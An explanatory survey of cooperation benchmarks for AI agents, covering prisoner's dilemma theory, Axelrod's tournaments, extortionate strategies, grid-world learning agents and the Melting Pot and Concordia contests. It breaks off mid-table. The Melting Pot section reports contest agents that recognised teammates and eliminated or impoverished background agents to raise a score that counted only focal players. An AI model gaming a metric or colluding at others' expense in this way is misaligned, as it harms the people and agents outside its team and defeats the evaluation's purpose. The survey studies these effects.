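# Measuring cooperation in AI agents with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and reputation games

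## The games and the parts of a benchmark

Cooperation benchmarks for AI agents have software players, today mostly large language models, play small games for points. The games are social dilemmas, in which all players do better if all cooperate, yet each is led to act selfishly, either because that is better whatever the others do or because step-by-step reasoning of this kind leads there. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this kind around 1980, researchers on learning agents took up the method in the 1990s, and language models have been playing since about 2023. Such tests are still a small part of AI evaluation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks that public leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and found only two that concern several agents at once.

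Scores for similar models often conflict, partly because the rules of the games differ. Even a detail as small as whether the players know which round is last can affect the scores, and a little game theory is enough to see why.

### A single round

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its name comes from Albert Tucker's story of two arrested accomplices. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points for the player who picks the row, using Axelrod's values.

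| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

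Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, which matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that two players score less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could gain 2 points by defecting.

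### Repetition and the last round

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and see all past moves, so a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Two rules for doing this are common in the literature. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection, then always defects.

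Neither rule supports cooperation between strictly self-interested players who know when the game ends. Suppose the experimenter announces ten rounds. In round ten, no later round remains in which to punish defection, so both players defect, as they would in a single-round game. Both foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, leaves permanent defection as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which the strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points those strategies would never lead to.

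Backward induction can work even when players don't know the exact number of rounds. If they all know that the game cannot go past round 100, they can begin the induction there, an observation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kavka in 1983. Telling a strict reasoner in the prompt that the game will last between 10 and 20 rounds therefore gives it the same grounds for defecting as telling it that the game will last exactly 20.

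The induction holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also remain certain after a long run of mutual cooperation, which should never happen under the same theory. If one player has a slight doubt, early cooperation can be the better choice. People in long games of fixed length play much as they do in games of open length until the final few rounds, so an agent that cooperates before an announced end has not necessarily made a mistake.

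### When cooperation can hold

Experimenters avoid backward induction by making the end of the game uncertain. After every round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, so players never know whether a round is the last. The average game has 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is two when δ is 0.5 and five when it is 0.8.

Suppose now that both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in this round, R in the next with probability δ, and so on:

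R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects collects T once. The opponent then defects for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect too, for P in each later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when the total from cooperating is no smaller than the total from defecting. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the threshold:

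δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For Axelrod's payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who defects gains two points now but loses two in every later round. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the expected loss just equals the gain.

The threshold applies to grim trigger, which has the harshest punishment available. Tit for tat punishes less severely, so it needs a higher continuation probability. A player facing it can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and defect again. This cycle is unprofitable only if δ is also at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds here. At a continuation probability of 0.6, two players using grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium, but two using tit for tat are not.

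Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change the partner's later moves, so permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium however long the game is likely to last. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium for any share of mutually cooperative rounds, from none to all. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote a 1993 complaint by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments with people, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience wherever no equilibrium could support it, and they conclude that such support is necessary for lasting cooperation. Their 2016 survey, *On the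 Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, finds across many experiments that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

Cooperation rates can differ widely even when the payoffs and continuation probability are the same. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against GPT-5.2 with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. These payoffs give a grim trigger threshold of 7/20, or 0.35. The continuation probability was 0.80, well above that threshold, so theory strongly supported cooperation. The model also opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, yet the human participants cooperated in only 49% of rounds. When a single free-form chat was added before the first round, with the payoffs and continuation probability unchanged, they cooperated in 84%.

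### Groups and donors

The public goods game carries the dilemma over to groups. Each of n players has an endowment e and contributes some part of it, g. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor α, larger than 1 and smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Player i ends up with

e − gᵢ + (α/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each unit contributed raises the group's wealth by α − 1 but returns only α/n to its giver. This marginal return is below 1. Tewolde and colleagues set α = 1.5 and give each of three players one unit. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free rider ends with 2 and a lone contributor with 0.5. If the group repeats the game and everyone stops contributing permanently after any defection, the earlier derivation applies with T = 2, R = 1.5 and P = 1, and the threshold is again 0.5.

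In the donation game a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, with b larger than c. The payoffs for one donation are

donor: −c, recipient: +b

and both get 0 if the donor refuses. If two players each decide at the same time whether to donate to the other, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Receiving without giving earns T = b, exchanging donations earns R = b − c, mutual refusal earns P = 0, and giving without receiving earns S = −c. Put into the threshold, these values leave

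δ ≥ (b − (b − c)) / (b − 0) = c/b

The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* is a donation game. Each player gets one point regardless and can give up one point to give the other player two, so the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a donation game, a player gives up the same number of points by cooperating whatever the partner does. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition, because a player who cooperates loses two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector.

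Researchers like the donation game because it also works among strangers. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a donor becomes a recipient in the following round, always with a new partner, so nobody can repay anybody directly. Cooperation must then rest on indirect reciprocity, meaning that players help those who have helped others. If everyone can see the whole record and refuses to help anyone who has ever defected, a donor who gives up c now keeps the prospect of receiving b one round later, so giving is worthwhile when δb ≥ c. This is again the threshold c/b, with δ as a discount factor on future payoffs, which has the same effect in the formula as a continuation probability. If only the donor and recipient see what happened, universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when δ meets the threshold. How observers should turn a record into a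 good or bad reputation is a separate problem.

### The five parts of a benchmark

To build a benchmark, researchers fix the game, the players, the way of eliciting moves, the schedule of opponents and the score. *CoopEval* is a convenient example because it specifies all five.

Its games include the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game above, each played once and also repeatedly. A game here includes the payoffs, the rule for ending and the information players see. In the repeated version, δ is 0.8 and players see the last three rounds. Ending the game at random would add noise, so the software plays 15 rounds and weights each by its chance of occurring.

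Each of the six players is a language model together with its settings. Gemini 3 Flash counts as two players, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

Axelrod's programs produced moves when their code was run, but a language model needs a prompt, and researchers have many choices in how to write it. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own total points, leave out the name of the game, and replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral tags. They also ask for a probability for each action and sample the move from those probabilities themselves, because language models are poor at choosing actions randomly, even when that is their strategy.

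The schedule determines which agents play each other. Games between copies of one agent are called self-play, and games between different agents are called cross-play. An agent's field is the set of opponents it is scored against and the proportion of each. *CoopEval* runs every possible combination of its models three times. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, instead placed language models in a field of 240 classical strategies.

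The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Over ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, constant defection scores 50 points against an opponent who always cooperates, while tit for tat scores 30. Against grim trigger, constant defection scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while tit for tat again scores 30. In a mix of these two opponents, constant defection ranks higher if more than four in nine are unconditional cooperators, and lower if fewer are. Tewolde and colleagues accept that in games like these they can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents.

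### Four things a score may mean

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent chose the cooperative action. The rate alone does not establish a disposition, a lasting tendency that ought to persist when the partner or the wording changes, though many readers treat it as one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also interprets its results this way, as "strategic dispositions" that come out of training without any developer having chosen them. But the rate can change with the partner even when the agent's rule stays the same. Tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator and in one round out of ten with a constant defector. To test the effect of wording, the researchers registered tests with cover stories, other goals and personality prompts but did not run them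 at scale. An instruction to maximise points also makes the rate harder to interpret, since an agent that follows it may be revealing what it thinks will score well and very little about its inclinations.

An agent's total points measure its skill at earning them, and a skilled agent may not cooperate often. Singh reports that language models matched and sometimes beat the best-known classical strategies on this measure. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that defecting can maximise points even in a repeated game, especially when a player knows the number of rounds and that the other player will always cooperate. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma of *CoopEval*, the older model GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and averaged 0.72 points, while the newer models nearly always defected and averaged 1.06 to 1.28.

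Some researchers care mainly about the welfare of the group. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. On that scale their models averaged 0.07 over four single-round games and 0.59 when the games repeated. In a donation game, welfare and the cooperation rate are nearly interchangeable, because every donation adds b − c to the total. With Axelrod's payoffs, pairs with the same cooperation rate can have different welfare. If one player always exploits the other, the pair has a cooperation rate of 50% and earns a combined 5 points a round. A pair that cooperates together in half the rounds and defects together in the other half has the same rate but averages 4.

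Finally, a score may measure how closely a model's play fits an equilibrium, in which case a lower cooperation rate can be the better result. Zhu and colleagues tested models in a version of their donation game without any channel for reputation. Because self-interested players should always refuse to donate in this version, they treated lower cooperation as better. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never donated and fitted the equilibrium perfectly. GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time and fitted worse, though its group earned 0.72 points a round while DeepSeek's earned nothing. Such a score is informative only because this version of the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Once reputations can circulate and δ reaches c/b, universal refusal and steady giving are both equilibria, and a model could score perfectly with either.

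## Tournaments of written strategies since Axelrod

Robert Axelrod wanted to know how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well, but existing research gave him little help. Axelrod (1984) points out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that nearly all laboratory experiments used people who were seeing the game for the first time. He therefore asked people who had studied the game to write programs to play it against each other. Later tests of cooperation in software, including those with language models, reuse much of this design.

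### Axelrod's two tournaments

Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Axelrod added a program that cooperates or defects at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, in games of exactly 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He ran the schedule five times to make the scores more stable, then ranked the programs by average points per game. Each player gets 600 points if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect.

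Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won with 504 points. Like tit for tat, the next seven programs were what Axelrod called nice, meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last two rounds. The lowest of these eight scored 472 points, while the best of the other programs scored 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages.

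Programs that occasionally defected without provocation usually lost points as a result. One called Joss plays tit for tat, but defects one time in ten after its opponent cooperates. In a game that Axelrod prints in full, Joss defected in round 6, tit for tat retaliated in round 7, and the two programs then took turns defecting. Another random defection by Joss in round 25 started a second series of alternating defections on top of the first, so both programs defected in every round from then on. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

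For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants a detailed analysis of the first and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries. Entrants in the first tournament had known that each game would last 200 rounds. The new rules instead gave a 0.99654 probability of continuing after each round, which makes the median game length 200 rounds. Axelrod drew five lengths at random (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. Entrants did not know these lengths, so they could not write programs that timed a defection for the last round.

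Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat again in the second tournament. Nobody else submitted it, and it won again, though narrowly. It averaged 434.73 points against 433.88 for the runner-up, in games where constant cooperation earns 453. Axelrod reports that the average payoff across all entries rose from 2.10 points a round in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second, or from 0.55 to 0.80 on the 0-to-1 welfare scale of Tewolde and colleagues. Both tournaments used the same payoffs, but the second had a different rule for ending games and a different set of entrants, who had read what worked in the first.

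Axelrod then asked what would happen if people kept resubmitting successful programs and dropped unsuccessful ones. He gave all programs an equal share of a simulated population and updated the shares from one generation to the next:

new share = old share × (program's average score / population's average score)

Each program's score changes with the current mix of programs. This kind of calculation is called replicator dynamics. By the fiftieth generation, the programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost vanished. A program by Paul Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs, then died out once they were gone. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing fastest after 1,000 generations. However, no new programs could enter, so the simulation could only show which existing entries would outlast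 the others.

### How much depended on the opponents

Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod sent it to entrants in the first tournament as an example of how to write a program, but nobody submitted it. When he later ran it against the same field, it averaged 532 points and would have won easily. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th.

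Part of the reason was a new program called Tester, which defects in the opening round and backs down if the opponent ever retaliates. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects every other round. Tit for two tats never sees two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and alternately earns 3 points and 0 points, an average of 1.5 a round. Against Tester, it scored about 225 points a game less than tit for tat did. Tester itself finished only 46th.

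The outcome of the first tournament also depended heavily on a single program. Leslie Downing's entry estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose whatever would score best in the long run. It began by assuming that opponents did not respond at all, which led it to defect in the first two rounds. Six of the eight nice programs never recovered from this start and scored between 158 and 309 points against it. The other two, tit for tat and the second-placed program, scored 597 and 601. Removing Downing's program from Axelrod's published score table and recalculating the averages moves an entry by the psychologist Rudy Nydegger from third place to first, with about 509 points. Tit for tat falls to 498, a fraction of a point ahead of the program that originally came sixth.

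Axelrod knew that success depended on the opponents and tried to measure how much. In the second tournament, he found that a program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores, so he used those five to represent the field. He then calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments. Five of them each gave one representative five times its original weight, and the sixth did the same for the variation the representatives left unexplained. Tit for tat won five of the six and came second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the real tournament. Its victory therefore did not depend on the exact mix of entries. But all six variants reuse the same 63 programs, written by people who had just read that tit for tat won the first tournament.

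Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that the format, the measure of success and the payoffs also mattered, and that Axelrod never justified his choices. They divided the 15 programs from Axelrod's first tournament into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways. The winner of each group went on to a final, which they scored from Axelrod's table. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42% of the time, but won only 11% of the tournaments. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. The entry by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, the paper's first author, won 25%, after coming sixth in the original tournament.

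These percentages are less damaging than they look, because most finalists were nice programs, which cooperate with each other almost to the end, so tiny differences decided the finals. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's each earned 600 points against tit for tat, which earned 595 against each of them. Those are exactly the scores that result when one player defects in the last two rounds. The defector gets 5 + 1 points in those rounds instead of 3 + 3, so it loses nothing, while tit for tat gets 0 + 1. The format changed the winner largely because the last round was known in advance, a feature Axelrod had already removed from his second tournament.

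Changing the measure of success matters much more. If the winner is the program that outscores the most opponents, tit for tat comes last with no wins. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can tie with an opponent but never beat one. Rapoport and colleagues find that the program with the most wins, by the sociologist Scott Feld, had come 11th on points. They note that most sports rank competitors by wins. Axelrod had answered a similar proposal in his book, arguing that players who care only about beating their opponent are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and permanent defection is the dominant strategy. That answer seems right. Ranking by wins is reasonable, but it no longer rewards cooperation.

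Rapoport and colleagues give less evidence for their critique of the payoffs. They conjecture that tit for tat would lose if the temptation were 200 points and the sucker's payoff −200, with 1 point for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection, but they did not run this tournament. They do cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### Errors in moves

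Axelrod's programs always made the move they had chosen, and their opponents always saw it correctly. Researchers call random errors in making or seeing a move "noise", and tit for tat handles noise badly. If two copies of it are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another error occurs. That error may restore cooperation or start mutual defection, which lasts until the next error. In a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the errors are. Each copy then averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

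Whether tit for tat wins a tournament with noise depends on how the other programs handle errors. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the opponent's move. Tit for tat still won, because many of its rivals were even less forgiving. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a new tournament with noise. Tit for tat did rather poorly, and the successful strategies were generous ones that cooperated more than their partners did.

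Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three strategies for coping with noise. Generous tit for tat leaves some defections unpunished. Contrite tit for tat does not retaliate when it is punished for its own accidental defections. Pavlov switches its move whenever its last payoff was low. They found that generosity worked very well against opponents that had not adapted to noise, while contrition was better against opponents that had.

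But generosity does not always help. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the original programs with a 1% chance that any move would flip. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds and tit for tat in 70%. The winner thus did better by cooperating slightly less than its opponents, the reverse of what Bendor and colleagues had found in 1991. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the entrants of 1980, since many would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

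### Teams and extortion

In 2004, twenty years after Axelrod's book, a new competition allowed people to submit several programs each. It received 223 entries, and its games included some noise. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs that opened their games with an agreed sequence of moves. When two of them identified each other by this sequence, one cooperated for the rest of the game while the other defected. The team's programs defected against outsiders to hold down their scores. Southampton took the first three places, while many of the programs that helped its winners finished near the bottom.

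A program earns 5 points a round from a helper and 3 from an ordinary cooperator. If a quarter of its opponents are helpers, its average rises by half a point a round. In Axelrod's second tournament, only about 0.14 points a round separated first place from fifteenth. The helpers' sacrifice also lowers the combined payoff of each pair from 6 points to 5, so a team can win by reducing the group's total payoff. The ranking by points then depends as much on how many programs each entrant submitted as on how well any one of them plays.

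William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player using a zero-determinant strategy can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. The player needs to remember only the last round. For example, an extortionate version can make its surplus over the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection three times as large as the opponent's.

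The construction rests on a simple fact. For each outcome of a round, consider how much the player's probability of cooperating changes from that round to the next. In a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. The player can therefore make each change proportional to

(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1)

and the average of this expression must be zero too, which is exactly the relation the player wants. Dividing by 26 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

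| Last round | Value of the expression | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the player defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

This strategy averages 3.73 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, which averages 1.91. It averages only 1 point against tit for tat, which keeps the two scores almost equal. The only equal scores that fit the relation are 1 and 1, so the game ends in permanent defection. Two extortioners also average 1 point each when they play each other.

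Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament that included zero-determinant strategies in 2012. A generous one, ZD-GTFT-2, had the highest score but did not win the most matches. Its rule ensures that, in the long run, it falls short of 3 points a round by twice as much as its opponent does, so it can tie but never win. Permanent defection, by contrast, can never lose a match. Knight and colleagues later added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament. ZD-GTFT-2 came first there too, with 2.834 points a round, and tit for tat came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered across the ranking.

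### A shared library of strategies

Researchers long had trouble comparing tournaments because the programs entered in them were lost. According to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Axelrod's second tournament was the only well-known one whose full source code survived. The paper introduced Axelrod-Python, a free software library for running tournaments, to which anyone can add strategies. It held 136 strategies at the time and has since grown to more than 200.

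With a large library of strategies, researchers can systematically vary which ones compete. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2020) used data from 45,686 tournaments, with 195 strategies according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary. Some of its conclusions agree with Axelrod's advice to reciprocate and to avoid defecting first when there is no noise. But contrary to his advice not to be envious or too clever, successful strategies were often complex and a little envious, meaning willing to outscore some opponents. They also adjusted how much they cooperated to the average level of cooperation in their tournament.

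Algorithms produced some of the strongest strategies in the library. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues had algorithms search for strategies that score well against the library's other entries. One result is a lookup table covering 64 situations, defined by the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two. An evolutionary algorithm filled in the table by repeatedly altering candidate tables and keeping those that scored best.

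Knight and colleagues also used the library to check Axelrod's second tournament. They got the original Fortran programs to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen that had come third in 1980 won about 31%. It plays much like tit for tat but can break out of alternating defections, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or very uncooperative. Axelrod's published ranking came from a single run, and with other random choices he might well have announced a different winner.

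One entry, written by Danny Champion, fell from second place in 1980 to 12th in the reproduction. Its code counted the opponent's cooperative moves but did not reset the count between games. Knight and colleagues corrected this error for their repeats but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

Tit for tat usually wins when Axelrod's entries make up most of the field. Knight and colleagues added between one and four of 209 library strategies to those entries in every possible combination, which gave nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on how many strategies they added. But when all 272 strategies played together, it did not make the top fifteen. The evolved lookup table came first, and ten other trained strategies were among the top fifteen. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. The trained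 strategies had an advantage because most of their opponents came from the library they had trained against. They might do worse against unfamiliar strategies.

Tit for tat's cooperation rate also moved with the field and the noise. Knight and colleagues list these figures:

| Tournament | Tit for tat's cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's second tournament, reproduced | 92% |
| The same, with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies added | 89% |
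| Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament | 73% |
| Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise | 70% |

The drop of 22 percentage points from the first row to the last comes from a 1% chance of error and the way the other programs react to it.

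## Learning agents in grid worlds and tests with unfamiliar partners

A player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperates by choosing one of two moves. Outside such games, cooperation usually takes many actions, and often no single action counts as cooperating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats cooperation as a property of a policy, the whole rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. A policy can be more or less cooperative, and an agent may see what its partner is starting to do before committing itself. The researchers trained agents in small grid worlds, where the agents had to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

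### From behaviour back to a payoff matrix

In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error which actions bring more reward, a method called reinforcement learning. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a removed rival stayed away long, and less where apples were plentiful.

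Gathering has no move called "defect", so the researchers classified policies by how often an agent fires while both agents are in play. A policy counts as cooperative if this rate is below one threshold, as defecting if it is above a second, higher threshold, and as neither if it is in between. They took their cooperators from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They then paired the policies in every combination and averaged the points to get the four payoffs, R, S, T and P.

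The world is a sequential social dilemma if these averages satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, along with at least one of these conditions:

greed: T > R

fear: P > S

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The definition also includes chicken, which has only greed, and the stag hunt, which has only fear. Including the stag hunt makes the definition looser than the usual idea of a social dilemma, because a selfish player in that game does best by cooperating with a partner who can be trusted to cooperate too.

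Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, as were some in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because they were better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Cooperation rates in games like these therefore partly measure skill.

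In both grid games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma such patience helps to sustain cooperation. The likely reason in Gathering is that removing a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it has the apples to itself.

### Clean Up and Harvest

In Clean Up, a public goods game set in a grid world, seven players earn a point for every apple they collect in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as pollution steadily builds up in a nearby river, and they stop growing once it passes a certain level. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, so they contribute to the public good by giving up time they could have spent collecting apples.

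In Harvest, players can use up a shared supply of apples. A picked apple grows back with a probability of 2.5% per step if three or more apples remain close by, 0.5% if two remain and 0.1% if one does. If none remains, it never grows back. A player alone has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the game, but in a group someone else may take it first.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, measured the incentives in both worlds. They trained defectors on their own individual reward and cooperators on the whole group's reward, then mixed the two in different proportions. In Clean Up, the motive for defecting is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard. In Harvest, the motive is fear. An agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but not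 if some others defect. On the open version of the map, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's returns.

### Melting Pot

Agents that learn together can become so used to one another that they do badly with other agents, and this weakness doesn't show up in their scores with their training partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests that detect it.

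Each test starts from a world such as Clean Up. Researchers may train their agents there for as long as they like and by almost any method. The designers of Melting Pot separately train a population of bots for the same world, and the agents never meet these bots in training. In the test, the agents share the world with some of the bots and cannot learn any further. The agents under test are the focal players and the bots are the background players. A world together with a particular background population makes up a scenario. The score is the average return of the focal players:

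score = (total points of the focal players) / (number of focal players)

Points earned by the background players do not count.

In resident scenarios, the focal players are the majority. One resident scenario in Clean Up puts four focal players with three bots that never clean, to test whether the focal players keep cooperating when others free ride. In visitor scenarios, the focal players are the minority and may have to adapt to the habits of the bots. The first version also had scenarios in which copies of a single agent fill every place. These expose agents that rely on others to do a particular job.

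The designers trained the bots by rewarding them for specific events in the world and combined the resulting behaviours with hand-written rules. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when at least two other players are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios.

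The first results showed why unfamiliar partners matter. In a world based on the stag hunt, two learning algorithms did about equally well in training whether agents pursued the group's reward or their own. With unfamiliar partners, the agents trained on the group's reward fell closer to random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

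### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023, researchers ran a public contest on four of the worlds: Clean Up, a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game about dividing territory. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 73 teams submitted agents during development, when they could study 22 public scenarios. The final used 51 other scenarios, whose bots the teams could not inspect. In a ten-day practice phase, however, the teams had received scores on 12 of these 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Of the 23 teams that reached the final, eight beat the best of the earlier baseline algorithms.

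The winning entry used handwritten rules instead of learning. Its team wrote separate rules for each of the four worlds and improved them by watching how they performed. The rules could distinguish focal players from background players, much as the Southampton programs of 2004 recognised one another by their opening moves. Many of the high-scoring teams left the background players with poor returns. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory. Only focal players' points counted towards the ranking, so teams were not penalised for this.

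The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and they concluded that a future contest should measure welfare in several ways. They also regretted ranking teams by a single average, since the top two did very well in a few worlds and very badly in others. In the prisoner's dilemma world, the winner was the weakest of the eight entries they analysed in detail. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used the contest data to estimate profiles of the entries' cooperative abilities.

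### The Concordia contest

The next contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, used text instead of a grid. It ran on Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a software game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five worlds. In one, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking. In the others, merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play small games that include the prisoner's dilemma. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

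Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the prompts it sends to the model before acting, so the contest compared ways of using a model rather than the models themselves. Gemma 2 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario, agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

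After a first stage with unfamiliar background players, the top five entries and the baseline played one another. The table shows their rank in each stage by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses.

| Agent | First stage, out of 26 | Final, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 4 |
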